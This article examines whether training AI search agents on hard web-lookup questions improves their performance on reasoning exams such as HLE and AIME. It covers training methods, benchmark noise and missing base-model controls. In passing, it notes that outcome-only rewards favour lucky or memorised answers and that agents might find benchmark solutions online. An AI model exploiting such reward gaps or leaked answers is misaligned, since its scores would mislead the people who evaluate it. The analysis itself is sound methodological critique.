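# Do gains from training an AI agent on search tasks transfer to other kinds of reasoning?

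## Search agents, reasoning benchmarks and the meaning of transfer

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by repeatedly reasoning, calling search or browsing tools, and reading the results. Developers train these agents mostly on hard factual questions whose answers have to be pieced together from several web pages. Many then test the trained agent on mathematics, science or logic exams that were not part of its training, and describe good results as generalisation. In *WebExplorer*, for example, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions about Wikipedia-style facts and reported "strong generalization" to an academic exam with many science problems.

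If that description is right, search questions would be a convenient way to train a model to reason about almost anything, because they are easy to produce in bulk and their answers are easy to check. But a search-trained model can also score well on a reasoning test for other reasons, some of which have nothing to do with the training.

### One question, step by step

Questions in BrowseComp, a widely used test of search agents, describe their answer only through vague clues. Liu and colleagues give a worked attempt at a question in this style from their own training data. The task is to find how much money an unnamed crowdfunding campaign raised. The clues concern a small games publisher in a county next to the nation's capital. One of its founders had earlier made a pulp adventure game that won a silver award for its rules. The campaign came six years after the award and ran across two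 calendar years, and the founder reached a milestone age while it was open.

The model begins with a thought, which is free text that splits the question into its clues. It then writes a tool call containing three search queries, one of them "pulp adventure game silver award game mechanics ENnie". The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and step limits. It runs the queries and pastes the results, called the observation, back into the model's input. The results mention *Spirit of the Century*, a pulp game that won a silver ENnie for best rules in 2007.

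In its next thought, the agent considers that title, then searches for information about its publisher, Evil Hat Productions, based in Silver Spring, Maryland. In the third round, it focuses its queries on 2013 and finds the Kickstarter campaign for a game called *Fate Core*. In the fourth, it opens the campaign page and finds the dates, December 2012 to January 2013. In the fifth, it searches for the founder's birthday. Its sixth thought ends with the answer, 433365, and no tool call follows.

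The full record of such an attempt is a trajectory. One with $n$ thoughts has the form

$$(\text{thought}_1, \text{call}_1, \text{observation}_1, \ldots, \text{thought}_n)$$

and in the attempt that Liu and colleagues print, $n$ is 6, with five tool calls in between. The model produces every new thought and action with the whole record so far in front of it. Engineers call this pattern ReAct, for reasoning and acting.

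The agent's first query includes the word "ENnie", the name of a prize for tabletop games, although the word isn't in the question and no search results had come back yet. The model must have supplied it from its weights, the numbers that hold what it picked up in earlier training, so even this textbook example of searching relies partly on memory. For the birthday search, the only result that Liu and colleagues reproduce is about a different man of the same name, who died in 1971. The agent answered anyway, and because the final figure was correct, the attempt went into the training data as an example to imitate.

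### How training produces a search agent

The base model here is the model as it stood before search training, and it may already have had other training. In *OpenSeeker-v2*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 that had already been trained in long reasoning, so any good reasoning score from their agent may be due in large part to that earlier training.

Training a search agent starts with a large set of hard search questions. People write these too slowly, so developers have a language model browse the web, write questions about what it finds, and make the clues less specific. Liu and colleagues made about 40,000 questions this way.

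The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example trajectories. Liu and colleagues had a stronger commercial model attempt the questions, discarded every attempt that ended in a wrong answer, and trained their 8-billion-parameter model on about 13,000 of the rest. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model is trained to match a teacher's outputs. The trajectories include the teacher's reasoning as well as its searches, so a later gain on a mathematics test could come from either. Du and colleagues stopped after SFT. They used 10,600 trajectories, averaging about 65 steps each, after dropping any that reached the answer in too few tool calls.

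Liu and colleagues go on to reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes its own attempts and a reward strengthens the ones that succeed. Their reward is

$$R = 0.2 \cdot R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{correct}}$$

The first term of the reward depends on whether the thoughts and tool calls have the right form. For the second, another language model compares the final answer with the reference answer. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses these rewards to update the model. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, eight in this case, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the weights to make above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less so.

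Suppose all eight attempts are well formed and two are correct, with each reward term worth 0 or 1 before weighting. The correct attempts score 1.2 and the others 0.2, for an average of 0.45, so GRPO makes the two successes more likely and the six failures less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are equal and GRPO can't learn from comparing them, which is one reason developers care so much about choosing questions of the right difficulty.

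Apart from the format check, this reward depends only on the final answer. Careful reasoning earns the same reward as a lucky guess or an answer remembered from earlier training. The procedure therefore does not favour a general method over a narrow trick if both reach the reference answer.

### Tests of search

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes BrowseComp as a set of 1,266 fact-seeking questions with short, checkable answers. One question, whose answer is Plastic Man, asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, has a backstory involving selfless ascetics, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. Liu and colleagues report that human annotators failed on more than half of the questions even with two hours for each. In their own 2025 runs, Claude 4 Sonnet, then a leading commercial model, scored 12.2%.

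Leading models now score around 90% on BrowseComp. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists 91.5% for that model and 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A June table in R&D World (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% when it works alone and 93.3% when several copies work as a team. Developers normally run BrowseComp with search tools because it measures search.

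Most papers on open search agents include two smaller tests, GAIA and xbench-DeepSearch. *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes both. GAIA consists of everyday assistant tasks that require tools, web navigation and multi-step planning, and researchers usually use a text-only subset of 103 tasks. xbench-DeepSearch has 100 problems that test deep retrieval. Agents have tools on both tests. The best systems' current scores are harder to determine because OpenAI's launch table includes neither test. Liu and colleagues measured 70.5% on GAIA for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, and Du and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter agent reached 78.0% on xbench-DeepSearch in 2026. The strongest models of late 2026 would very probably beat both scores.

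### Tests of reasoning

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong secondary-school students. Its two papers each year contain 30 problems in total, and each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at doctoral level. The "GP" stands for "Google-proof", because its writers meant the questions to be hard to answer with a quick search. BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), which Google DeepMind released in 2025, has 23 kinds of text puzzle, such as tracking shuffled objects, working out who is lying, or finding the error in a table. Developers usually run all three closed-book, without search or any other tool, though some also report AIME results with a code interpreter.

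At least two of these tests are now too easy for the leading models. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. OpenAI's table omits AIME and reports 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems are far more difficult. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond under "Legacy Evaluations". OpenAI's table also omits BBEH, so the current top score on that test is unclear. All three tests are still useful for the much smaller open models that academic groups use in their training experiments.

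Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the reasoning benchmark that search-agent papers cite most readily. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 experts. They cover more than a hundred subjects, with an emphasis on mathematics, and include only questions that the leading models of the day got wrong. The best model in the paper's first results scored 13.4%.

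Developers run HLE both with and without tools. In OpenAI's table, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2%. A copy of Anthropic's table on the site Tabbit lists Fable 5.1 at 60.9% without tools. Some of the remaining errors are due to mistakes in HLE itself. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of HLE's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. In September 2026 HLE's creators released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 80.2%.

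### What counts as transfer

Transfer is the change in score, on a task the training did not cover, that the training itself causes. To measure it, one tests the trained model and its own base model on the same target under the same conditions and subtracts:

$$\text{transfer} = S(\text{trained}, \text{target}, c) - S(\text{base}, \text{target}, c)$$

Here $S$ is the score and $c$ stands for everything else about the test: the harness, the tools, the prompt, the limits on steps and tokens, and the grader. The result can be negative, because a model trained intensively on one thing may get worse at others. This loss is called specialisation cost.

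The choice of $c$ can change scores substantially. Chen and colleagues built a version of BrowseComp in which agents search a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents instead of the live web, so experimenters can change the search engine without changing the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions with a classic keyword-matching engine and 70.1% with a modern neural one, a gain of 14 points without any training. Anyone who compares a trained agent that has a search tool with a base model that has none will count such gains as transfer. Comparing the agent with another developer's model is no better, because the two differ in much more than their search training.

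Another problem is that some of the tests are small. If we treat the questions as a random sample of those that could have been set, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points on GAIA's 103 tasks, about 9 on AIME's 30 problems, and about 1 on the 2,158 text-only HLE questions that Tang and colleagues use. A three-point rise on AIME therefore means very little by itself. Liu and colleagues average four runs per question, which reduces the noise from the model's own randomness but adds no new questions.

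Transfer also comes in degrees. Near transfer is improvement on tasks that resemble the training tasks, as when an agent trained on BrowseComp-style questions gets better at GAIA or xbench-DeepSearch. Far transfer is improvement on tasks that share little with them, such as closed-book AIME or BBEH, where the agent can't look anything up. Near transfer is useful and unsurprising. The claim that search training improves reasoning in general is about far transfer.

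### Why HLE with a search tool is an awkward case

HLE mixes two kinds of question, which complicates its use as a test of far transfer. Liu and colleagues use it that way because it is full of hard science and their training data is not. Phan and colleagues told contributors that questions must be "non-searchable", but the same rules allow questions on "precise historical details, trivia, local customs". Their published samples show how different the resulting questions can be.

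One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in the hummingbird's tail supports. An agent can answer this by finding the right anatomical paper. Another defines a random process that moves an edge around a graph, and asks for which class of graphs the process always settles into a uniform distribution. A search may turn up the general theory of such processes, but the solver still has to work out on which graphs this process can reach every state. A third gives a verse of a Hebrew psalm and asks for its closed syllables according to recent scholarship on medieval pronunciation. The solver has to search for the rules and then apply them.

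A single HLE score combines all of these. If a fifth of the questions could be answered by lookup, and search training raised an agent's success on them from 20% to 45%, its total score would rise by 5 points even if it had become no better at deriving answers. That gain would be near transfer, although HLE has a reputation as a test of far transfer.

The label "with tools" covers more than search. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), a web summary of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview lists web search, page fetching and code execution, with a working budget of up to three million tokens. The model scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Running HLE without tools prevents the model from looking up answers, but it can still use whatever it remembers, which may include the answer to the question about hummingbird tendons.

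A search-trained model's good score on a reasoning benchmark has five possible explanations. Tools and extra computation at test time can raise any model's score, with or without search training. The training may have taught the model a general strategy, such as splitting a problem, checking candidates or abandoning a dead end, and developers would need to show this to claim that its reasoning generalises. The model may instead have memorised a search pattern, a fixed sequence of moves that works on questions built like the training questions and fails when their form changes. It may recall an answer that was already in its weights before it searched. Or it may find the benchmark's own question or solution on a public page, a risk that led Du and colleagues to block links to the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face during their tests.

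## What search-trained models have scored on reasoning benchmarks

Much of the published evidence for transfer consists of HLE scores from small open agents. Liu and colleagues trained WebExplorer-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues trained OpenSeeker-v2-30B, which has 30 billion. *WebSailor-V2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba agent of the same name. All three agents had search tools during the tests.

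| Agent | Training stage | BrowseComp (%) | HLE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebExplorer-8B | after SFT | 7.9 | 16.0 |
| WebExplorer-8B | after RL | 15.7 | 17.3 |
| WebSailor-V2-30B | after SFT | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| WebSailor-V2-30B | after RL | 35.3 | 30.6 |
| OpenSeeker-v2-30B | after SFT (no RL) | 46.0 | 34.6 |

HLE is the only academic reasoning exam in the three groups' results tables. They omit AIME, GPQA Diamond and BBEH, although Alibaba has also published mathematics scores for Tongyi DeepResearch, a comparable agent. The tables don't show how well the agents reason without search.

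Liu and colleagues support their claim of generalisation by comparing WebExplorer with older agents four times its size, and put its lead on HLE at "nearly 5 points". WebExplorer's 17.3% is that far ahead of ASearcher-Web-QwQ's 12.5%, but only 1.5 points ahead of WebThinker-32B's score and behind AFM-32B's 18.0%. WebThinker scored 15.8% on HLE despite solving just 2.8% of BrowseComp, so an agent evidently doesn't need much skill at hard searches to score in this range.

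WebSailor-V2 scored 30.6% on HLE, narrowly beating the larger DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters and scored 29.8%. Li and colleagues conclude from WebSailor-V2's results that strong retrieval "can profoundly enhance" a model's "logical reasoning abilities". Du and colleagues treat HLE as one of four agent benchmarks and attribute their own results to harder and richer training data.

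### HLE points gained per BrowseComp point

WebExplorer and WebSailor-V2 both have a score from before RL and one from after it, so we can work out how far HLE moved while BrowseComp was improving:

$$\text{WebExplorer: } \frac{17.3 - 16.0}{15.7 - 7.9} = \frac{1.3}{7.8} \approx 0.17$$

$$\text{WebSailor-V2: } \frac{30.6 - 23.9}{35.3 - 24.4} = \frac{6.7}{10.9} \approx 0.61$$

These ratios are more informative than the raw scores because each one compares a model with an earlier version of itself. If the harness and its limits stayed the same, the HLE gain measures transfer from the RL stage.

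WebExplorer's 0.17 is the better guide to what search training does by itself, because its training questions were all about Wikipedia-style facts and its only tools were a search engine and a page reader. RL nearly doubled its BrowseComp score but raised its HLE score by only about a twelfth, the smallest improvement on the seven benchmarks Liu and colleagues tested. Even that gain may come from looking up more rather than reasoning better. During RL, the agent's average number of tool calls rose from about 11 to more than 16 per question, and an agent that looks up more will probably find more answers to the searchable part of HLE.

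WebSailor-V2's ratio is more than three times as high, but Li and colleagues also trained it on a dataset called IterBench to improve its mathematical and academic reasoning. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that this data "specifically bolsters" the reasoning that benchmarks like HLE require. That is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the HLE score validates the benefits of retrieval. Their results table has no row for a model trained without IterBench, so the 6.7 points could come from the search questions, the academic questions, or both. The agent could also run Python code and search Google Scholar, both of which are useful on a science exam. The base models also differ in size, and a 30-billion-parameter model may gain more from RL than one with 8 billion.

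For the search benchmarks, Li and colleagues also compared RL's effect on the agent's single-attempt success rate with its effect on the share of questions solved at least once in three attempts. On BrowseComp, RL raised the single-attempt rate by 10.9 points and the three-attempt rate by 7.5. The gains were 8.1 and 2.9 points on GAIA, and 12.0 and 3.0 on xbench-DeepSearch. They interpret this to mean that on the easier benchmarks the agent mostly became more reliable at questions it could already solve sometimes. They did not publish this comparison for HLE, so we can't tell whether the agent learned to solve new kinds of exam question or just made fewer mistakes on familiar ones.

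We can't calculate a ratio for OpenSeeker-v2 because it has only one training stage. The first version doesn't help either, because *OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a BrowseComp score of 29.5% for it but no HLE score.

The nearest substitute is to compare OpenSeeker-v2 with WebSailor-V2 after supervised fine-tuning, since both started from the same Qwen3 model. OpenSeeker-v2 scores 21.6 points higher on BrowseComp and 10.7 points higher on HLE, so its lead on HLE is about half its lead on BrowseComp. But OpenSeeker-v2 was allowed 200 tool calls and a context window (the text a model can take in at once) of 256,000 tokens, while WebSailor-V2 was allowed 100 calls and 128,000 tokens. The training data and tools also differed, so the comparison controls for very little besides the base model.

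### The missing base-model score

None of these three results tables includes the base model's HLE score in the same harness. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because without that score nobody can calculate how much the full training transferred.

WebExplorer's published table doesn't show how much training contributed to its final 17.3% on HLE, because it doesn't report a score for the base model, Qwen3-8B, with the same search engine and page reader. If the base model would have scored 10% with those tools, training added 7.3 points, which would be impressive for an agent that had practised only on trivia. If it would have scored 17%, training added almost nothing, and if it would have scored 19%, training lowered the score.

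The harness can contribute a lot to these scores. When WebExplorer opens a web page, it sends a question about the page to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model from Google, which reads the page and returns an answer. Gemini may therefore do some of the work on a hard science question. Only a test of Qwen3-8B in the same harness, without the search training, could show how much of the score comes from this help.

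The comparison between SFT and RL doesn't fill the gap, because it leaves out the effect of SFT, and there is good reason to think SFT matters. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) retested several small models on mathematics under uniform conditions. OpenThinker, which was fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning, scored 30.5% on AIME 2024 and 26.0% on AIME 2025. The model it started from scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

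That training did not involve search. The written reasoning in WebExplorer's and OpenSeeker-v2's SFT data could have had a similar effect, unless their base models already reasoned so well that they had little left to gain.

Comparing a search-trained model with its base model when both use search tools could exaggerate the transfer. The base model may format its tool calls badly or stop searching too early, which would lower its score even if it reasoned just as well. A second comparison, with both models closed-book, would avoid this problem.

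Researchers in this field run controlled comparisons of training methods. *PrimeSeeker* (2026), for example, compares two reward schemes by starting both from the same SFT checkpoint, with the same questions and the same number of attempts per question, so that only the reward differs. But its benchmarks all test search and tool use. A similar comparison of models with and without search training, using a closed-book exam, would test transfer much more directly.

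### Why correlation across models is not transfer

Comparing search and reasoning scores across many models does not make up for the missing control, because models that search better do not always reason better. In Du and colleagues' comparison table, OpenAI's o3 beats Google's Gemini 3 Pro on BrowseComp, 49.1% to 37.8%, but trails it on HLE, 20.2% to 45.8%.

This comparison doesn't rule out transfer either. OpenAI's search training may have improved o3's reasoning even if a newer model scored higher because it had better training of other kinds.

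Comparing more models doesn't settle the question. Fourteen entries in Du and colleagues' table have both BrowseComp and HLE scores, and the correlation between the two is about 0.3. Without o3 and OpenAI's Deep Research, it rises to about 0.7. A correlation that changes this much when two entries are removed is weak evidence. Du and colleagues also took the other developers' scores from technical reports and public leaderboards, which did not share common test conditions.

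*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison of 11 large models, all described as running in one harness. Their BrowseComp and HLE scores have a correlation of about 0.74, but with so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.93. Some scores may also not come from fresh runs, since DeepSeek V3.2's results on the English and Chinese versions of BrowseComp match those in Du and colleagues' table to the decimal.

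Even if we take the correlation at face value, search training may not explain most of it. In a linear fit across the 11 models, each additional BrowseComp point goes with about 0.95 more HLE points. When Liu and colleagues used RL to improve a single model's searching, each additional BrowseComp point came with only 0.17 more HLE points. The models and score ranges are too different for an exact comparison, but we would expect a gap this wide if most of the correlation came from something else. The most obvious candidate is general ability, since larger and better-trained models usually do better on both tests.

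The influence could also run the other way, with good reasoning making a model better at search. The study's main contribution is a search benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, whose questions depend on facts less than 90 days old so that models can't answer them from memory. Across the same 11 models, scores on this benchmark had a correlation of about 0.87 with HLE scores but only 0.53 with BrowseComp scores. HLE, a hard academic exam, therefore predicted performance on unfamiliar searches better than BrowseComp, an established search benchmark. This difference is at least as consistent with strong general reasoning improving search as with search training improving reasoning, though 11 models are too few to make much of it.

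### How much of a score is noise

If an agent answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On HLE's text-only set, OpenSeeker-v2 scores 34.6% and REDSearcher, its closest rival of similar size, scores 34.3%. The gap is six or seven questions out of about 2,150. It is smaller than the standard error of about 1 point, so it doesn't show which agent is better.

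WebExplorer's gain of 1.3 points is harder to judge. If Liu and colleagues used the text-only set, each of their two HLE scores has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 1.1. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both versions of the model answered the same questions and the scores were averaged over four runs. The gain may well be real, but it is small enough that a repeat of the experiment could plausibly find a gain half or twice as large.

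WebSailor-V2's 6.7 points are about five standard errors on the text-only set. *SlimSearcher* (2026), another search agent, uses a smaller set of 500 text-only HLE questions, which roughly doubles the standard error. Even then, 6.7 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

The search scores are noisy too. Du, Ye and colleagues tested the first OpenSeeker on only 200 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions to save resources, and *PrimeSeeker* also uses subsets of 200. At a score of 29.5%, the standard error on 200 questions is 3.2 points. The first OpenSeeker led WebLeaper, an agent from Alibaba, by 1.8 points, or fewer than four questions.

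Mathematics contests are much worse in this respect, since a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on AIME 2024 and two other mathematics sets, changing only the random seed, which fixes a model's random choices between possible next words. They reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because independent answers to 30 questions can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points. Even 5 points is larger than many of the improvements developers announce. Moving the same model to a different computing cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points.

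Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested models that other groups had trained with RL on mathematics. The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but in the retest Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for its base model. Another model, LIMR, scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its base, but on AIME 2025 it scored 7.8% and its base 8.7%. Among the models built on the same small base as Open-RS1, only DeepScaleR showed a robust gain across the benchmarks.

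All of these models were trained directly on mathematics. Any improvement in mathematics from search training would presumably be smaller, so a single run of AIME would have almost no chance of detecting it.

In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model 64 times on AIME 2024. Individual runs ranged from 20.0% to 43.3% and averaged 31.2%. The first four runs averaged 25.0%, about six points below the overall average. Liu and colleagues average four runs, which is reasonable for a benchmark the size of HLE but quite inadequate for AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for small benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues calculate that their four models would each need between 73 and 116 runs to estimate an AIME 2024 score to within one point either way, at 90% confidence.

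Running a test more times does not remove differences in how groups set it up. On GPQA Diamond, Zhu and colleagues found that changing the order of the answer options, or the position of the correct one, usually changed scores by more than 5 points. They measured 40.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose developer officially reported 33.8%. They advise researchers to rerun the baseline model under identical conditions instead of copying its published score. None of the three search agents' HLE results include such a rerun.

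The discrepancies can be even larger when models use search tools. *REDSearcher* (2026) lists an HLE score of 50.2% for Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, while *LiveBrowseComp* lists 29%. Both papers list the same BrowseComp score for it, 60.6%. The 21-point gap on HLE is three times WebSailor-V2's gain from RL.

Researchers can also deliberately raise a score by changing the test conditions. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports an exploratory HLE test in which a 120-billion-parameter open model scored 25.6% with one attempt per question. Selecting among several attempts, partly by how well the retrieved documents supported each one, raised the score to 32.5%. This 6.9-point gain required no training and was slightly larger than WebSailor-V2's gain from RL.

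## How tools and extra computation raise a reasoning score

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) compares Alibaba's search agent with its base model on two mathematics contests, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 (the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament), and on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The agent beat the base model on both contests, which seems to be the evidence missing from the HLE tables. The developers describe "substantial improvements over the base model".

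The two models took the tests under different conditions. The agent had a search engine, a page reader, Google Scholar, a file parser and a Python interpreter, while the base model had no tools. The developers credit search for the gains on questions that depend on knowledge, and Python for the gains in mathematics. Their comparison is useful to someone choosing between the two systems, but it doesn't measure how much the search training improved other kinds of reasoning.

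A Python interpreter is a large advantage on AIME, because a program can find some answers by trying every possibility. Suppose a problem asks how many positive integers below 1,000 are divisible by the sum of their digits. Solving it by hand takes a careful argument with many cases, but a program of a few lines can check all 999 numbers. A model that writes this program avoids most of the reasoning that the contest was meant to test.

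SimpleQA has even less to do with reasoning. It tests what a model remembers or, if the model has a search engine, mostly whether it can look things up.

The comparison doesn't show whether training made Tongyi DeepResearch better or worse at mathematics, because the developers changed the model and its tools at the same time. If training made it worse, the interpreter could have more than made up for the loss.

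### Splitting the gain into three parts

To separate the two changes, one has to test both models in both conditions, which gives four scores:

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | $B_0$ | $B_1$ |
| Trained model | $T_0$ | $T_1$ |

The Tongyi comparison is $T_1 - B_0$, the difference between opposite corners of the table. It is the sum of three parts:

$$T_1 - B_0 = (T_0 - B_0) + (B_1 - B_0) + \big[(T_1 - T_0) - (B_1 - B_0)\big]$$

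The first part is the effect of training when neither model has tools, which is closed-book transfer. The second is the effect of tools on the base model. The part in square brackets is the interaction, or how much more the tools help after training than before.

Suppose a base model scores 20% without tools and 28% with them. After search training, it still scores 20% without tools but scores 35% with them. A developer who compares the trained agent using tools with the base model without them would report a 15-point gain. Training without tools contributed $20 - 20 = 0$ points, so closed-book reasoning did not improve. Tools alone contributed $28 - 20 = 8$ points, and the interaction between training and tools contributed the other $(35 - 20) - (28 - 20) = 7$. Connecting the base model to the same tools would have produced more than half of the reported gain without any training.

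Even if the 7-point gain is real, it could have several causes. The agent may have learned a general strategy of checking each candidate answer against every condition in the question. It may have memorised a sequence of queries that suits these test questions. Or it may just have stopped writing malformed tool calls. Any of these could raise the score with tools from 28% to 35% and leave the closed-book score at 20%. The unchanged closed-book score doesn't rule out the general strategy, because the agent can't check candidates by searching when it has no search tool. Telling these causes apart requires changing the questions as well as the tools.

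The interaction is also hard to measure precisely because it combines the errors of four scores. With the invented figures above, and if the four scores were independent, the interaction's standard error would be about 2 points on HLE's text-only questions but about 16 points on a 30-problem AIME. Giving both models the same problems reduces the error, though probably not enough to make a 7-point interaction on one AIME convincing.

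A ceiling on the score can reverse the sign of the interaction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tools raise a base model from 80% to 95% and a trained model from 88% to 96%. Training improved the score both with and without tools, but the interaction is −7 points (8 − 15) because the trained model made fewer mistakes that tools could fix.

### What happened when researchers tested both conditions

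Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most complete use of this design in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, a study of models that look at images. They trained two models with RL to use a crop-and-zoom tool, which enlarges part of a picture, on about 15,000 questions, and rewarded only correct final answers. At 21 points during training, they tested each model with and without the tool on six benchmarks, so they could track the closed-book gain and the interaction separately.

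Most of the improvement appeared without the tool. Ma and colleagues added up the size of each component over training, and the change in the tool's benefit made up 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. For Qwen3-VL, the tool's benefit shrank because accuracy rose faster without the tool than with it.

Their results also show that tools can lower a base model's score. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training with the tool, averaged 48.4% without it and 42.2% with it. When the prompt described the tool but the model couldn't use it, the average was 42.6%, so almost all of the loss came from the distraction of the description. Qwen3-VL had earlier training with the tool, and its average rose from 53.0% to 61.2% when the tool was available.

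A search agent's base model may lose points in the same way. Ma and colleagues found that RL mainly reduced this harm and did little to help the models use the tool on images they had been getting wrong. They examined the questions that Qwen2.5-VL, without the tool, failed both before and after training. With the tool available, the trained model still failed 370 of these questions, and in 271 of those failures it never zoomed in. The researchers sampled 100 cases and judged that the model should have zoomed in on 82 of them.

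Ma and colleagues then trained both models on the same questions without the tool. These control models scored 64.4% and 67.8% when tested without tools, almost the same as the 63.6% and 68.1% of the models trained with the tool. The improvement evidently came from practising the questions. If a search-trained model got better at closed-book mathematics, researchers would need a similar control before attributing the improvement to searching.

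*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that another visual agent, trained and tested without tools, reached 58.1% accuracy, 1.1% lower than an otherwise identical agent that had been free to use tools but had stopped using them by the end of training. The paper interprets this as a sign that early experience with tools acted as scaffolding for later reasoning. That would be a form of transfer, but such a small gap is weak evidence for it, and Ma and colleagues' control shows no consistent advantage from training with the tool.

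Tools should account for more of a search agent's score than of a zooming agent's, because search brings in facts the model may never have held, while zooming shows part of an image it already has. *ProtAgent* (2026), which describes a small model trained to answer questions about proteins using databases, is consistent with this. Training clearly helped, since with the same tools the model scored 15% on 100 unfamiliar questions after SFT and 57% after its full training, a difference of 42 points (95% confidence interval 31 to 53). But when the researchers removed the tools, its scores on the database tasks fell back toward the base model's, so on those tasks it had mostly learned to use databases.

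We learn less if we remove the tools only from the trained model. *Adaptive Tool Generation with Models as Tools and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a "massive performance drop" when an agent trained on questions that chain several facts together lost access to its tools. That drop is $T_1 - T_0$, which equals the base model's gain from tools plus the interaction. We can't separate the two without the base model's scores with and without tools. A model that has always trained with tools may also do badly without them because it keeps trying to call them.

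None of these experiments tests a web-search agent on a mathematics or science exam. They show that how much each part changes the score, and even whether it raises or lowers it, depends on the tool and the model, so we can't use these results to estimate the missing Tongyi scores.

### More attempts at the same question

Extra computation can also raise a score after training has finished. In Tongyi DeepResearch's Heavy Mode, several copies of the agent research the same question in parallel. Each copy writes an answer and a compressed report of its findings, and a synthesis model uses all the reports to produce the final answer. The reports are short enough that the synthesis model can compare many attempts without running out of context.

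Heavy Mode raised the agent's HLE score from 32.9% to 38.3% with no further training. This 5.4-point gain is close to the 6.7 points that WebSailor-V2 gained on HLE from its entire RL stage. Heavy Mode raised the BrowseComp score much more, from 43.4% to 58.3%.

The ordinary agent solved 45.9% of HLE questions and 59.6% of BrowseComp questions at least once in three attempts. Heavy Mode nearly matched that figure on BrowseComp, but its gain on HLE was only about two fifths of the gain needed to match it. The comparison is rough, since Heavy Mode may use more than three copies of the agent. One plausible explanation for the difference is that extra attempts help most where answers are easy to check. A correct BrowseComp answer is easy to recognise because it fits all the clues, whereas choosing between two physics derivations may take the same skill as producing one.

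The Tongyi developers also found that their agent's BrowseComp score rose steadily with more interactions and a longer context. They allowed up to 128 tool calls per question.

This complicates the four-way comparison, because "with tools" can cover very different amounts of computation. RL increased WebExplorer's tool calls by about half, and an earlier version of the model might achieve some of the same improvement if told to keep searching. Even closed-book, a trained model may write longer reasoning than its base. The two models may also use different numbers of tokens under the same limit. Researchers should therefore report how much computation each model used, and ideally compare the models at several budgets.

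### Help from the harness

Some tools contain another language model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash in WebExplorer's page reader. The page reader in Tongyi DeepResearch also returns a summary instead of the full text, so both agents' scores depend partly on how well their page readers work.

Because the harness affects scores, Liu and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Kimi K2 in WebExplorer's harness on every benchmark. o3 scored 20.2% on HLE in that harness, compared with the 24.9% listed by the Tongyi developers. The comparison does not include a run of the untrained Qwen3-8B, which would have supplied $B_1$.

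A harness can also take over an agent's record-keeping. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-1*, trained a 20-billion-parameter model to collect documents that another model uses to write an answer. Their harness keeps a list of candidate documents, records which claims the model has checked, removes duplicates and flags names that appear in several documents. When they switched off all these aids without altering the trained model, its recall (the share of all relevant documents that it included in its final selection) fell from 58.4% to 51.3% on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions.

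The untrained model did far worse, partly because it left out relevant documents it had already found. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles, it found 81.9% of the relevant documents but included only 39.5% in its final selection. The trained agent found 86.0% and selected 84.1%. Most of that improvement came from selecting more of what it found, and the harness may also have helped, because it automatically adds the top eight results of the first successful search. On the harder BrowseComp-Plus questions, the trained agent also found many more of the relevant documents, 66.5% compared with 24.6% for the untrained model. Jiang and colleagues' results are good evidence that training improved search itself, but recall doesn't measure reasoning about the documents.

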